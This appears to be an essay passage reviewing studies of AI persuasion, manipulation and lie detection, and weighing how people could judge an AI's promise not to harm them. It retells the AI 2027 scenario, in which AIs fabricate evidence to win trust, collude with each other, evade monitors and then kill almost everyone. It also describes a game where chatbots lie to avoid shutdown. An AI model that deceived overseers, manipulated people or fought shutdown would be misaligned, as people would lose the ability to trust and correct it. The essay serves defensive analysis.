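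The same researchers also tested behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21p.

Most of these effects fade. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the AI no longer had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. But the first donations were not returned, and an AI that wants people to disarm likewise needs them to believe it only until they have done so.

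Trust built over time may be more dangerous than a single conversation. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied scams in which criminals befriend their victims for weeks before asking for money. Victims can often withdraw small gains at first, which convinces them that the investment is sound. In a week-long experiment, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners they believed to be human, one of which was a language model. They trusted the model more than the human partner, and they complied with its requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human's. The sample was very small, and the participants had no reason to suspect an enemy.

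### How well people spot a lying AI

Visitors to an Italian science festival played a game that comes closer to the problem of judging an AI's promise. In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), a player questions two chatbots about an imaginary crime, knowing that one of them is free to lie, and then shuts one down. Both chatbots are told that their survival depends on winning the player over.

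Players found the lying chatbot in 56.6% of 415 games, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Asking more questions didn't clearly help, and players who directly accused a chatbot of lying did worse than those who didn't. But the liar hedged more often than the other chatbot and answered with a question three times as often. A simple statistical model that used such features identified the liar 75.6% of the time.

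People don't seem to notice false claims in political conversations either. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

Giving people a lie detector helps less than it should. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An AI lie detector scored 0.90 by itself, but people who made the final decision with its advice scored only 0.76.

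### From housing policy to survival

None of these experiments shows how many people would believe an AI that promised to spare them. A ten-point shift in support for denser housing doesn't imply that an AI could shift people's estimate of their chance of survival by ten points. The participants had little at stake, and most of the political questions had reasonable arguments on both sides. People deciding whether to disarm would be dealing with a declared enemy, and they would presumably think harder and ask others for advice.

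In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using questions about the more ordinary topics of public policy, finance and health. The model's influence varied by topic and country. How often it used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how well it succeeded, so a negotiator couldn't judge the danger by counting those tactics.

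The kind of argument that works best may also be less useful to the AI here. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that an AI was much worse at talking people out of conspiracy theories when researchers forbade it to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. An AI could cite many facts about the medicines it had delivered, but no fact available today would settle what it will do after it wins. It could still invent evidence. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that people are not inherently more resistant to an AI that misleads them than to one that informs them.

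Other differences favour the AI. An AI that threatened everyone's life would have no trouble getting people's attention, whereas researchers doubt that people outside a paid study would sit through long political conversations with a chatbot. The AI could also talk to the same leaders for months. And where it is enough for people to give a promise a 3% chance of being kept, an effect much weaker than those in these studies could be decisive.

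### Consensus-1

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, people accept an AI's assurance and die when the AI breaks it. An American company's AI, Agent-4, has goals of its own. Researchers find warning signs, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 works out what evidence would make the committee trust it and produces that evidence.

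By 2029 both countries have AI-designed weapons and are close to war. Their AIs propose a settlement in which a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, will replace them both and have the goal of helping both nations flourish. The international monitors overseeing the replacement can check that the old AI is gone from the chips, but they can't check the new one's goals. The two AIs have built it to serve themselves.

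People then get cures for most diseases and a luxurious income. They know they could not win a fight, and they grow more trusting with every week that passes without treachery. Consensus-1 waits until it is very sure of success, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

Bayes' rule shows how the people in the story could have gone wrong. Suppose they begin with a 5% chance that the AI is restrained, and assume that an eliminator would attack in any given week with a probability of 5%. An eliminator would then stay peaceful for a year only about 7% of the time, so they should put the chance that the AI is restrained at 43% after one peaceful year and 92% after two. These figures follow correctly from their assumption, but the assumption is wrong. An eliminator that waits until it is safe to attack is certain to be peaceful until then, so the correct figure after two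 years is still 5%.

AI 2027 says its story would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many important people already believed it was safe. That is plausible, but the people in the story think the AI is on their side, and people whose data centres an AI had seized would start out far more suspicious. The story's coherence also doesn't show that its events are likely.

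### The case for open distrust

Suspicion can help protect people from AI persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short warning that language models may have motives to persuade and may present facts selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the models' influence by about half. In *Just the Facts*, however, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. The AI in that study was using evidence to correct false beliefs, so people may have had good reason to be persuaded despite the warning.

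Negotiators could also limit the length and speed of the AI's messages. In the debating experiments, the AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Experts could also check each claim before anyone replied. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the false beliefs an AI had produced, which suggests that experts could undo some of the damage if they were quick enough.

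A second AI might also help. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, found that private warnings from a monitoring model cut a manipulative AI's success rate from 65% to 30% in an experiment with 120 people. The essay *My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects more broadly that technology powerful enough to doom humanity would also give people powers far beyond today's. People with capable AI systems of their own might catch a lie they would otherwise miss, provided the AI being checked didn't supply those systems.

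Suppose three independent rival AIs watch the one that made the promise. If that AI is an eliminator, each rival has a 50% chance of finding proof that people can check, such as a hidden weapons factory. An eliminator would escape all three only one time in eight. If none of them found anything, the chance that the AI was restrained would rise from 5% to about 30%. This evidence comes from people's ability to expose a lie rather than from anything the AI has told them.

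The rivals have to be independent, however. In *AI 2027* the Chinese AI understands exactly what Agent-5 is doing, and makes a deal with it instead of warning anyone. A rival that wanted people's help for itself might accuse the AI whether or not it was guilty, so people should give weight only to accusations they can check. There must also be something to find, because an eliminator that had made no preparations, and planned to wait until people were helpless before deciding how to kill them, would pass every inspection.

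People who distrust AIs in general would sometimes reject an honest offer. In the monitoring experiment, the warnings also made people about 9 percentage points less likely to take good advice from a harmless AI. If only one AI in twenty is restrained, rejecting its offer is a small loss compared with surrendering to the other nineteen.

Exposing a false promise could save many lives if it happened before people disarmed, even though it wouldn't give anyone a weapon. In the earlier example, each person complied because the promise offered a 3% chance of survival and resisting with too few others offered 1%. If public exposure cut their belief in the promise to 0.5%, resisting would be the better choice however many others joined. Enough people might then resist to get the 40% chance that none of them could get alone.
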